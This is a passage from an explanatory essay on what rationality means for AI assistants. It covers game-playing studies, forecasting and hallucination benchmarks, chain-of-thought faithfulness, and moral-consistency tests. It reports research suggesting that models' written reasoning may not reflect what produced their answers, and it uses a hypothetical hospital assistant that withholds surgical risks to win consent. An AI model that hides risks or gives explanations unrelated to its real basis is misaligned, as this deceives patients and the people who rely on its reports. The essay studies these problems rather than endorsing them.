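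A shortcut sometimes gives the same answer as a full comparison. Suppose a patient compares two hospitals on three yes-or-no questions, which she weights 4, 2 and 1 and takes in that order. The first hospital does well only on the first question, and the second does well only on the other two. The first hospital wins by 4 to 3, so she could have stopped after one question. With these weights she can always stop at the first question on which two hospitals differ, because each weight exceeds the sum of those below it. If the weights were 4, 3 and 2, the second hospital would win by 5 to 4 and she would choose wrongly by stopping early, so the heuristic is rational for her only if her problem has the right structure.

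### Behaviour that breaks a textbook rule and pays

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi collect cases of what they call "rational irrationality", in which an agent does better by departing from perfect rationality. One case is a learning program that makes random moves. Suppose a program will choose between two options 100 times. The familiar option always gives a reward of 5. The untried option has a 0.4 probability of giving 10 every time and a 0.6 probability of giving nothing every time. Trying it lowers the expected reward on the first round from 5 to 4 but raises the expected total. A program that never tries it gets 500, while one that tries it once and then keeps to the better option gets 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 495 = 697 on average. Many learning programs explore more crudely, by making a random move on a small fraction of turns.

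Randomness also helps against opponents. Anyone who plays rock-paper-scissors predictably will lose to an observant rival. An agent can also protect itself against a hostile opponent with the *maximin* strategy, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, though this can reduce its expected profit. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also cite work in which, when information was very noisy, an agent that compared options with one another beat agents that only calculated each option's value. Many regard such comparison as irrational.

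Exploration can be rational under bounded optimality because the standard applies to whole programs, and a program that explores has higher expected utility than one that does not. Maximin is harder to justify this way because it helps only when opponents are hostile or erratic.

An agent can also look irrational because the observer has mistaken its goal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain the apparent irrationality of language models this way. They add that later safety training often makes a model worse at predicting text while making it seem more rational to people. Their explanation is a fair defence of the model as a text predictor, but it is a weak defence of the hospital's assistant, because Russell and Subramanian's definition takes the utility function from the task rather than the agent, and the hospital's task is to advise patients.

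### Models playing against people

Strategic games are a good test of this view because textbook play does not always win. In February 2026, Dolan reported in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* that language models play such games more mathematically than people do. The report was based on *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev et al., 2025), which used a guessing game that economists call a beauty contest. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction (such as two-thirds) of the average wins.

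If everyone guessed at random, the average would be about 50 and the target about 33. Players who foresee this will guess 33, which lowers the target to 22, and so on down to 0. When everyone picks 0, nobody can gain by changing only their own number. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*.

But 0 is a good choice only if the others reason the same way. Suppose a player guesses 0 against two people who guess 30 and 45. The average is 25 and the target is about 16.7, so the player who guessed 30 wins. A guess of 20 would have raised the target to about 21 and won.

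Alekseenko and colleagues gave five models 16 versions of the game from five earlier studies of people, and collected 50 answers from each model for each version. The table shows two versions that Rosemarie Nagel first ran with students in 1995. The bottom row shows the fraction of the students' average that a player should have aimed for, ignoring the small effect of the player's own guess.

| Player | Average guess when the target is half the average | Average guess when the target is two-thirds |
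|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.05 | 36.73 |
| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 22.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 22.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 16.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 14.86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Number to aim for | about 13.5 | about 24.5 |

All five models guessed lower than the students, and Llama came closest to equilibrium. Yet in the second game Llama's average guess missed the target by nearly 22, while the two GPT models' averages were within 3 of it. The study compared averages and did not count wins. The models also guessed lower when the prompt described their opponents as more reflective. This may show skill at predicting opponents, but the prompt also told each model that it had the same abilities as its opponents, so it may have been acting out the role it was given.

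With only two players, 0 is the best choice. The target is two-thirds of the midpoint between the guesses, so it always lies nearer the lower guess. A player who chooses 0 can never lose, which makes it a *dominant strategy*. The models did not explain this in any of their 500 answers to the two-player versions. Their average guesses against economics students ranged from 18.66 to 25.96. People often miss it too. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of an audience of decision researchers chose 0. The researchers told Dolan that their results "highlight differences rather than superiority".

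Other evidence doesn't support a general claim that models reason more deeply than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found that models in a beauty contest took at most about one step of reasoning, fewer than people in earlier experiments. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested newer models against records of human players and counted wins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, winning 17% of their sessions. GPT-5.4 won only 8%, although it answered 95.6% of questions from an economics olympiad correctly, against 78.4% for GPT-4.1. Knowing more economics did not always cost a model wins, since Claude Opus 5 scored 95.2% on the olympiad and won 16% of its sessions. (How good 17% is depends on the size of the group. It would beat chance among ten players but not among four.)

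In another game, people and models differed in how far they concentrated their resources. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which each entry divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and played every other entry. An entry won a state by making more trips to it than its opponent, and won the match by winning more states. An even split gives about 11 trips to each state. A player can beat it by neglecting one state and adding a trip to each of the others, and can beat that division by neglecting two. The most reliable entries concentrated on five states and left a few trips for the other four. Concentrating further did not reliably help. In the final tournament, about 48% of the human entries had five strong states, compared with 19% of the models' entries. Another 27% of the models' entries were close to an even split.

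That tournament had 207 entries from people and 207 from models. People took the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, against 4.37 for the models. But the models included some very small ones. Each entry played 413 matches, so the average score across the tournament was 206.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's entries averaged 294 and GPT-5's 277. The strongest models therefore did much better than a typical entry, though they fell short of the best people. Entries closed in November 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

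### Luck, the measure of success and the limits of optimisation

One objection to the whole approach is that an agent can succeed by luck. An assistant that tossed a coin might tell the heart patient to accept, and she might be cured. Defenders reply that V is an average over the environments an agent might face, so one good result has little effect on it, and tossing a coin would do badly over many patients.

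The reply is weaker when the luck lasts. Suppose 95% of a hospital's patients should accept their operations, and its assistant tells everyone to accept. It is right 95% of the time without considering anybody's case. If the machine could run a program that also identified the other 5%, the assistant would fail the standard of bounded optimality. If it could not, always answering "accept" might be the best program available. Defenders can accept this, as they accept the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot stove, but anyone who thinks rationality depends on an agent's internal states will not.

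Someone also has to choose the measure of success. In the guessing game where the target was two-thirds of the average, Llama ranked first of the five models when scored by closeness to equilibrium and last when scored by closeness to the number to aim for. A hospital could score its assistant by patients' health or by the number of operations sold. Russell and Subramanian accept that the designer supplies the utility function. Their theory shows how to pursue a measure but leaves open whether ends can themselves be judged. Others can at least dispute the measure if it is stated openly.

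The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks optimisation is too narrow a picture of reason. In *The Rationality of the Language Machines* (2026), he argues that mathematical rationality excludes whatever cannot be measured and requires unambiguous language, whereas ordinary language is always ambiguous and changing. Most people who consult a chatbot about a decision ask for advice rather than an optimisation program, and Recht compares this advice to the answers of a magic eight ball, a fortune-telling toy. Yet companies build these chatbots by optimising statistical fit, users' preferences and benchmark scores, which Recht describes as done "without understanding". He sees the fact that mathematical rationality produced such an irrational technology as support for his case.

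His last point doesn't show that the product is irrational, because evolution also worked without understanding when it produced human reasoning. He grants that models working as coding agents speed up programs better than any automatic tuning tool he has tried. Bounded optimality also doesn't require an agent to think in numbers. Russell and Subramanian note that an agent need not contain a utility function, so a program that discusses a patient's fears with her in ordinary language could be the best one available.

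His complaint about measurement is harder to answer. Someone still has to put a value on each conversation's outcome, and the patient may have gaps in her preferences that no single number can represent. In practice, companies optimise what they can count, such as users' ratings, and a patient may give a high rating to advice that merely agrees with her.

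## The view that rationality is responding correctly to evidence and reasons

Many philosophers hold that rationality is responding correctly to reasons. On this view, an assistant that ignores the trials and a patient's scans is irrational, however consistent its answers are. Advice that merely agrees with the patient may still turn out well, but that would not show that the assistant had considered this evidence.

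### What coherence leaves out

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. These beliefs are inconsistent. He could make them coherent by deciding that he can fly, but that would hardly be reasonable. Broome has pointed out that if following from something one believes were enough to make a belief reasonable, any belief would be reasonable, because every belief follows from itself.

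Coherence in the usual, narrow sense is a relation among beliefs and intentions, and it leaves out perceptions. Someone who looks out at pouring rain can believe that the day is dry without contradicting any of her other beliefs. Some philosophers reply that a broader notion of coherence includes responding to evidence. If a person's evidence consists of her own mental states, then responding to it is a way of making those states fit together. But a baseball fan might sincerely overrate the evidence that the Orioles will win today. Her belief lacks support, yet it conflicts with nothing else in her mind, and a tester would need to know something about baseball to find the error.

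Coherence norms may also conflict with one another. In *Rationality is not coherence*, Heinzelmann (2024) argues that it is sometimes impossible to satisfy both of two norms for intentions. *Enkrasia* requires an agent to intend to do what it judges it ought to do and can do. *Persistence of Intention* requires an agent, other things being equal, to keep its intentions over time.

Suppose the heart patient decides on Monday to have the operation, but on Tuesday, having learned nothing new, judges that she ought to refuse it. Enkrasia now requires her to intend to refuse, while Persistence seems to require her to keep Monday's intention. A defender of coherence can answer that her change of mind means other things are no longer equal, so whether the two requirements conflict depends on how one reads that clause. Someone who thinks rationality is responding correctly to reasons can ask what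 the trials and her own wishes support. If they support the operation, Tuesday's judgement was the mistake, and correcting it removes the conflict.

Judging a system by how well it responds to evidence requires more of the tester than Andrews's tests do, because the tester must either know what the evidence supports or wait for events to show it.

### Updating on a new scan

*Bayes' rule* gives the credence that an agent should have in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

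P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the credence in H before seeing the evidence E, and P(H | E) is the credence afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing E whether or not H is true.

Before her new scan, the heart patient had a credence of 0.8 that the operation would cure her. Suppose the scan shows a stiff valve, and that this sign appears in 15% of the patients whom the operation cures and in 60% of those whom it harms. Of 1,000 patients like her, 800 would be cured, and 120 of these would have the sign. So would 120 of the other 200. Half of the patients with a stiff valve are therefore cured, and her credence should fall to 0.5:

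0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5

The operation is now worth 0.5 to her, on the scale that puts her present condition at 0.75, so she should refuse it.

By itself, the rule is a requirement of coherence, and a tester who knows no medicine can check whether a model follows it. An assistant that started with a credence of 0.1 in success could apply the rule correctly and arrive at about 0.03. The answer 0.5 is a response to the evidence only because the trials support the figures used to calculate it.

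### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can observe the right credence for a single patient, who will be either cured or not. Testers therefore collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened. A *scoring rule* turns each comparison into a number. The best-known one, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared error:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The tester averages the scores, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the patient recovers and 0.64 if she does not. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 gets an average score of 0.25.

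Squaring the error keeps forecasters honest. If a forecaster's real credence is q and she reports p, the score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what she reports, so she does best by making p equal to q. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. A forecaster with a credence of 0.8 would expect an average error of 0.32 if she reported 0.8 but only 0.2 if she reported 1, so she would do better by exaggerating.

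*Calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, is only part of a good score. If 80% of a hospital's patients recover, an assistant that gives every patient a forecast of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16 on average. Another assistant reads the scans and finds that half of the patients are certain to recover while the rest have a 60% chance. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it gets a better score of 0.12 because it used evidence the first ignored.

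### Forecasts of real events

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, such as which party will win an election. He cites ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. The systems that do this well are usually specialised ones from start-ups. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind, and Alexander expects them to match the top humans by the end of 2026. Good forecasting results are better evidence that a system responds to reasons than a high examination mark is, because its training text may have included the examination answers but could not have included the outcomes of future events.

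AI systems have a weaker record on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested the systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on these questions than on traditional ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought the systems still trailed the best human forecasters on conditional questions. The experts were preparing a new experiment to measure the gap.

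The heart patient is asking a conditional question about how she will fare if she accepts surgery and if she declines it. Even accurate answers could mislead her. If surgeons operate mainly on fitter people, patients who accept will do better partly because they were fitter to begin with. Alexander describes the same problem in politics, where a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy then stays bad. To separate causation from correlation, researchers at the institute use the strategy game *Freeciv*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which is impossible with a patient.

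Human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year, according to Alexander. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year at 5%, and AI then solved one. That forecast had a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that the forecasters have been slow to learn from their errors. Some experts deny that there is a problem to explain.

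### When the rational answer is "I don't know"

Sometimes the evidence is too thin for any answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and declining earns nothing. A model with credence p in its best answer can expect p − (1 − p)c points from giving it. This is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer is as bad as a correct one is good, the model should answer whenever its credence is above 1/2. If a wrong drug dose is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 9/10. Many benchmarks count only correct answers, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

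Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, designed a benchmark that penalises bad guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so c is 1. The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

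wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, gives it as 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini looks far more rational by this measure, but the other scores make the comparison less clear. Some table entries marked "about" or "over" were calculated from the published figures.

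| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | 67 | over 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4–5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 46 | 4% |

Fable is much more likely to guess than either Gemini model, but it has the highest net score because it answers more questions correctly. Opus also answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but its wrong answers cancel that advantage. A model can also have a low rate while answering very few questions correctly. In December 2026, LFM3-1.7B had one of the three lowest rates, 8%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%.

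A high guessing rate isn't always a sign of irrationality either. Suppose a model is certain of the answers to 50 questions and has a credence of 0.6 in its best answer to each of another 50. It should answer them all, since 0.6 is above the threshold of 1/2. It can expect 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for a net score of 60. Its guessing rate would be 100%, because it never declined. If it had declined the uncertain 50, its guessing rate would have been 0%, but its net score would have been only 50. A wrong answer counts against a model's rationality when the model's credence in it was below the threshold, and the guessing rate doesn't take credence into account.

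However, the threshold in a hospital is much higher than 1/2. An assistant that states a drug dose as fact when it is only 60% confident would be unsafe there, even if doing so raises its score on this benchmark. It could instead give its best guess, say that it is 60% confident, and leave the patient and her doctor to suspend judgement.

Models have improved a good deal, though not steadily. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra then went back up to 59%. (The firm revised its questions in between, but GPT-6 Astra scored 50% on the new set, so the revision does not explain the rise.)

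### Stoljar and Zhang's argument that ChatGPT does not think

Two philosophers have used this standard to argue that language models have no thoughts at all. The argument of Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, runs as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are by their nature rational.
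3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid. If its premises are true and ChatGPT thinks, then ChatGPT is both rational and not rational, which is impossible. A critic therefore has to reject a premise, and much depends on what "rational" means. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think* that Stoljar and Zhang count an agent as rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

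The argument for the first premise starts with a language model's training, which gives it information about words, such as that "France" often follows "Paris is in". If the model concludes from this that Paris is in France, it has moved from a claim about words to a claim about a city. Stoljar and Zhang think the model's evidence doesn't support such conclusions, because it is only about words.

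They consider the objection that the model's conclusions might also be about words, in which case its inferences could be good. They accept that this is possible but don't find it reassuring, because the model would at best be reasoning correctly about tokens. The concession seems to weaken their argument more than they acknowledge. By their own definition, a system that mostly reasons correctly about tokens is rational, so the first premise would be false of it. The argument could then show at most that ChatGPT does not think about the world.

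An obvious objection to the second premise is that people think, yet psychologists have found that they fail the Linda problem and many others like it. Stoljar and Zhang reply that their premise is generally true but not a necessary truth, so it allows for such errors. To support it, they describe a supposed thinker whose evidence never supports its conclusions, and say it would be better to deny that this individual thinks than to call it extremely irrational.

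Gottlieb and colleagues disagree, because a bad inference is still an inference. A mathematics teacher who finds a mistaken step in a pupil's work doesn't conclude that the pupil inferred nothing. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Cameron Buckner about lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand gets a kick in the head, but she has still made a judgement. Since inferring is a way of thinking, an irrational model would be a thinker. (Their own suspicion is that models, if they think, merely associate one idea with another, which would make them arational.)

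The individual in Stoljar and Zhang's example is always wrong, but their definition requires being right in most cases, so it also excludes an agent that is right a third of the time. Few people would say that such an agent does not think.

The first premise is hard to defend for the models of 2026. In the usual sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable, and facts about words can do that. If medical writing links a drug with rashes far more often than chance would explain, the drug probably causes rashes, provided that medical writers mostly know their subject. A patient who reads a drug's leaflet relies on words in much the same way.

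The forecasting results also count against the premise, which is about what would be true of a model if it did think. If the forecasting systems do think, their beliefs about future events are about as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, which would be very hard to explain if their evidence rarely supported those beliefs. High guessing rates are not enough to defend the premise, because Fable still answers 79% of the benchmark's questions correctly. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that these systems have no beliefs and draw no inferences, which may be true, but they would be assuming what their argument was supposed to prove.

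### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

A belief can fit the evidence without being a response to it. A juror who has heard conclusive proof of guilt but convicts because she dislikes the defendant's face has reached a well-supported verdict for a bad reason. Accuracy scores cannot show whether a model has answered for a bad reason. The model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, is the natural place to look for its reasons.

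Several experiments suggest caution in treating a model's written reasoning as the basis for its answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model that the group trained only on correct reasoning still sometimes wrote invalid steps and then gave the right solution.

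A team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much each reasoning step affected leading open models' answers to mathematics questions. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had hardly any effect, and removing half of them barely reduced performance. A step can have little effect because it is decorative, but also because another step supports the same conclusion, just as deleting one of two independent checks on a sum leaves the total unchanged. The results are therefore weaker evidence of decorative reasoning than they may appear. The same figures also imply that a large share of the steps did make a difference.

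Kambhampati thinks the text works rather like muttering to oneself to jog one's memory. On his account, it makes the model more likely to produce a good answer by retrieving something close to examples from its training, whether or not the words describe valid steps. His group argued in a 2026 conference paper that researchers should stop treating this text as a record of thinking. Quanta Magazine presents his account as a working hypothesis, and the researchers it interviewed accepted that failures in small open models may not occur in the newest commercial ones.

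Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of the sceptical research. He attributes reasoning models' failures on some puzzles in a 2025 Apple study to a training quirk that he says is absent from GPT-5.5 and later models. He also points to a famous geometry problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026, and says the model reasons as a human would. But the dispute over Apple's puzzles is mainly about how well models can reason. A model could solve every puzzle and still write an explanation that had little to do with its answer. Outsiders cannot easily check for this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. For the geometry problem, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

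This matters more when people cannot check the answer in some other way. A mathematician can verify each step of a finished proof, and if the steps hold, the proof is good however the model found it. The heart patient has no similar way to check the model's answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems. The studies so far show that a sensible explanation alone does not establish that a model relied on it, though they do not show that written reasoning is generally worthless.

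The hospital could get better evidence by varying the assistant's inputs. It could give the assistant the same trials and records many times, with a hopeful patient in half of the conversations and a fearful one in the rest. If the assistant's average credence in success were higher for the hopeful patients, their mood must have influenced it, even if the assistant mentioned only the trials in every explanation. The hospital could then keep the patient's mood fixed and change the scan to show a stiff valve. If the assistant's credence stayed at 0.8, it would not be using the scan, whatever it wrote about it.

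## The view that rationality includes moral judgement about ends

Suppose the hospital gives its assistant the single goal of filling the operating theatres. The assistant reads every scan correctly and its probabilities are coherent. It also works out that the heart patient is more likely to accept surgery if it tells her about the 80% chance of a cure and mentions the 20% chance of harm only when she asks. The assistant serves its goal well, but most people would say that something is wrong with it. Philosophers disagree about whether the fault is a failure of rationality.

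### Whether reason can judge ends

David Hume thought that people could use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want, but not what to want. In 1739 he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. A desire can be contrary to reason only indirectly, on this view, for example when it rests on a false belief. A torturer who plans carefully and knows all the facts would therefore count as rational. Humeans can still call him cruel and imprison him, but they think "irrational" is the wrong word for his fault. They can point out that someone could explain every fact to him and still find no mistake in his reasoning.

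Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that reason also limits which ends people may pursue. One of his tests is whether a person could want everyone to act on the same principle. The assistant's principle is to hide a risk whenever hiding it wins consent. If all advisers did this, patients would stop trusting them and hiding risks would no longer win consent, so the principle fails the test. Kant also held that people must never treat one another merely as means, which is how the assistant treats the patient. Some modern Kantians, such as Christine Korsgaard, argue that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own power to choose, and must then value the same power in others. The last step is the most disputed, because the torturer seems able to value his own power to choose and nobody else's without contradicting himself.

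Derek Parfit offered an argument against Hume that doesn't depend on Kant. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. His preferences are coherent and he has no false beliefs, yet he seems irrational. A Humean can reply that he is very strange but not irrational. Even if Parfit is right about him, it doesn't follow that cruelty is irrational, since the man's preference concerns his own pain.

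Nick Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. This claim concerns which machines are possible, so it does not settle whether rationality includes moral judgement about ends. A Kantian can agree that someone could build a brilliant machine with monstrous goals and still call the machine irrational.

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished two kinds of rational action. People are *instrumentally rational* when they choose means by their expected results, including side effects. They are *value-rational* when they act from a conscious belief that the act is right in itself, whatever its results. A value-rational assistant would tell the patient about the 20% risk because she is entitled to know, even if the hospital lost an operation. An ethical test can be used to examine whether a system keeps to a value when this means giving up other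 goals, which would be a failure on a test of efficiency. But Weber was classifying actions, and he did not think that reason could choose between ultimate values. A fanatic can be value-rational too, so a tester also needs some way to judge the values.

Many systems never judge their goals. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) discusses a design in which moral scores affect how a system pursues its goal but not whether it should pursue it. He objects that a moral system must be able to question its task, and may have to abandon even a good goal if every way of reaching it is bad. For example, launching a weather balloon is worthwhile, but not if a launch from any possible site would destroy a village's only source of clean water. A Humean could also want the hospital's assistant to have this ability, but would call it decency rather than rationality.

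### What an ethical test can measure

According to Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the idea that an AI system could show any moral competence was still fanciful in early 2022. Models now answer moral questions fluently, and the simplest way to test their moral competence is to compare their verdicts with people's. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,618 real dilemmas, each judged by several people. The models matched people where people largely agreed, but did much worse where people were divided.

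An AI system that gives an acceptable moral verdict may have copied it from its training text. A roadmap by Haas and colleagues distinguishes *moral performance*, which is giving acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling such copying from moral reasoning the "facsimile problem".

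One way to assess a model's moral judgement is to test whether it notices what matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores five abilities: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, linking them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising what information is missing. On standard vignettes, which point out the relevant features, six leading models generally did better than people without training in ethics. When the researchers buried those features among irrelevant details, the models generally did worse than those people.

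A model's moral judgements can also depend on details that should not matter. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) expanded moral dilemmas with details known to sway people, such as consequences, emotions and relationships. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested shifted towards breaking the moral rule at stake. This shift may be reasonable when the added detail is that more people will die, but less so when it only makes the story more moving. A tester must decide which details should count before scoring such shifts.

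### Whether models rank moral wrongs consistently

Researchers can test moral judgements for consistency without agreeing on which are right. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, examined whether five models' verdicts, collected between January and April 2026, fit any ranking of wrongs. They used seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of basic moral concerns: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The model read two one-sentence vignettes, each describing a breach of one principle, and replied with the number of the one it judged worse.

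Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six groups of vignettes, from most to least severe, and showed every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens "1" and "2", so they did not need to ask each question repeatedly.

A set passed the loosest test if one ranking of the seven principles predicted the model's more likely answer to every pair. A model with circular preferences, like the professor with the three contracts, would fail. Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) passed. A stricter test required the model to give the predicted answer a probability of at least 90% every time. Only 8 sets (13%) passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the loosest test on 9 of its 12 sets and the stricter test on none.

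The 60% is far above chance. If a model tossed a coin for each pair, its 21 answers would fit some ranking only about once in 400 attempts, since there are 2²¹ possible sets of answers and only 5,040 rankings. A single answer can also stop a set from fitting any ranking. If the other 20 fit a ranking, reversing the answer for any two principles that are not next to each other in it creates a circle.

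The effect of sentence order is harder to excuse, because no moral theory recommends choosing an option for its position. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two sentences changed the model's ranking or how it failed to have one. In one group of vignettes, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other. A habit of picking whichever sentence comes first would have this effect.

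A model might instead have several moral outlooks and draw on a different one each time, which could suit a system with many kinds of users. Wasson and colleagues tested for this as well. If P(x, y) is the probability that the model calls x worse than y, any mixture of rankings must satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

Suppose a model is certain that x is worse than y and that y is worse than z. Every outlook in the mixture then ranks x as worse than z, so the model should be certain about that pair too. If it gives x only a 50% chance of being worse than z, the sum is 1.5 and no mixture fits. With seven principles, the test also includes further conditions, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed it.

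When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people rank those two the same way. But for three of the models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets, so Wasson and colleagues call it an artefact. That may be slightly too harsh, because averaging over both orders cancels a habit of choosing the first sentence, and what remains could be a real but weak tendency. A weak tendency is still little help to a patient who asks her question once, in one order. The tendency may also have little to do with principles, because human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts in every group.

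All five models answered without reasoning first, because the method reads the first token. The experiment excluded Claude because Anthropic does not provide the token probabilities. Models that reason before answering may have firmer rankings, but this experiment could not test this.

### The argument that competence comes before content

Developers try to *align* AI systems, which means making them act on human values or intentions. People disagree about which values those should be. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, argue that whatever values a system is meant to follow, its verdicts must first stay the same when only the wording changes and be able to change when something relevant does. One hospital may want its assistant to put the patient's wishes first, and another may want it to defer to the surgeon, but a model whose verdict depends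 on the phrasing of the question will not reliably do either.

They turn this into four conditions, which they measure by how often a model takes a given action:

- **Stability.** Paraphrasing the situation does not change the rate.
- **Monotonicity.** As the stakes rise, the rate stays level or moves in one direction, without swinging back.
- **Decisiveness.** The rate is far from one half. At a single level of stakes, a model with rate p scores 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0 for a coin toss and 0.64 when p is 0.9.
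- **Pareto viability.** When everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authority permits it, the model takes it.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four, so a zero on any condition means zero overall.

Nine models acted as agents in three invented situations: a leak at a chemical plant, a chance to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and a customer's question about how a financial company uses personal data. Each model went through 10,500 trials, with five paraphrases and five levels of stakes. For eight of the nine, rewording one of the situations changed the rate by more than 50 percentage points at some level of stakes, and the largest change was 99 points. No model averaged more than 0.75 across the three situations, and a model that did well in one could do badly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21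 on the data question.

The scoring is neutral about content. On the data question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer the details, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's policy of restraint 85–90% of the time. Claude scored 0.81 and Kimi 0.80. Claude lost points because it kept giving the details even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

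This is a strong argument against trusting any moral test that uses a single wording. But the evidence doesn't support Libert and colleagues' further suggestion that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that can meaningfully be aligned. A model that responds consistently to the leak case can be aligned in similar cases, however it handles data questions. People's moral verdicts also shift with wording and order, but we don't conclude that people have no values to appeal to. The researchers warn against using the score as a training reward, because a model could raise it by following rigid rules.

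### Doubt about who should get the kidney

Some moral questions are hard enough that a sensible adviser would hesitate. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models hesitate too. The study, which appeared at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing in June 2026, gave nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choices that earlier researchers had given to people. Each choice was about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

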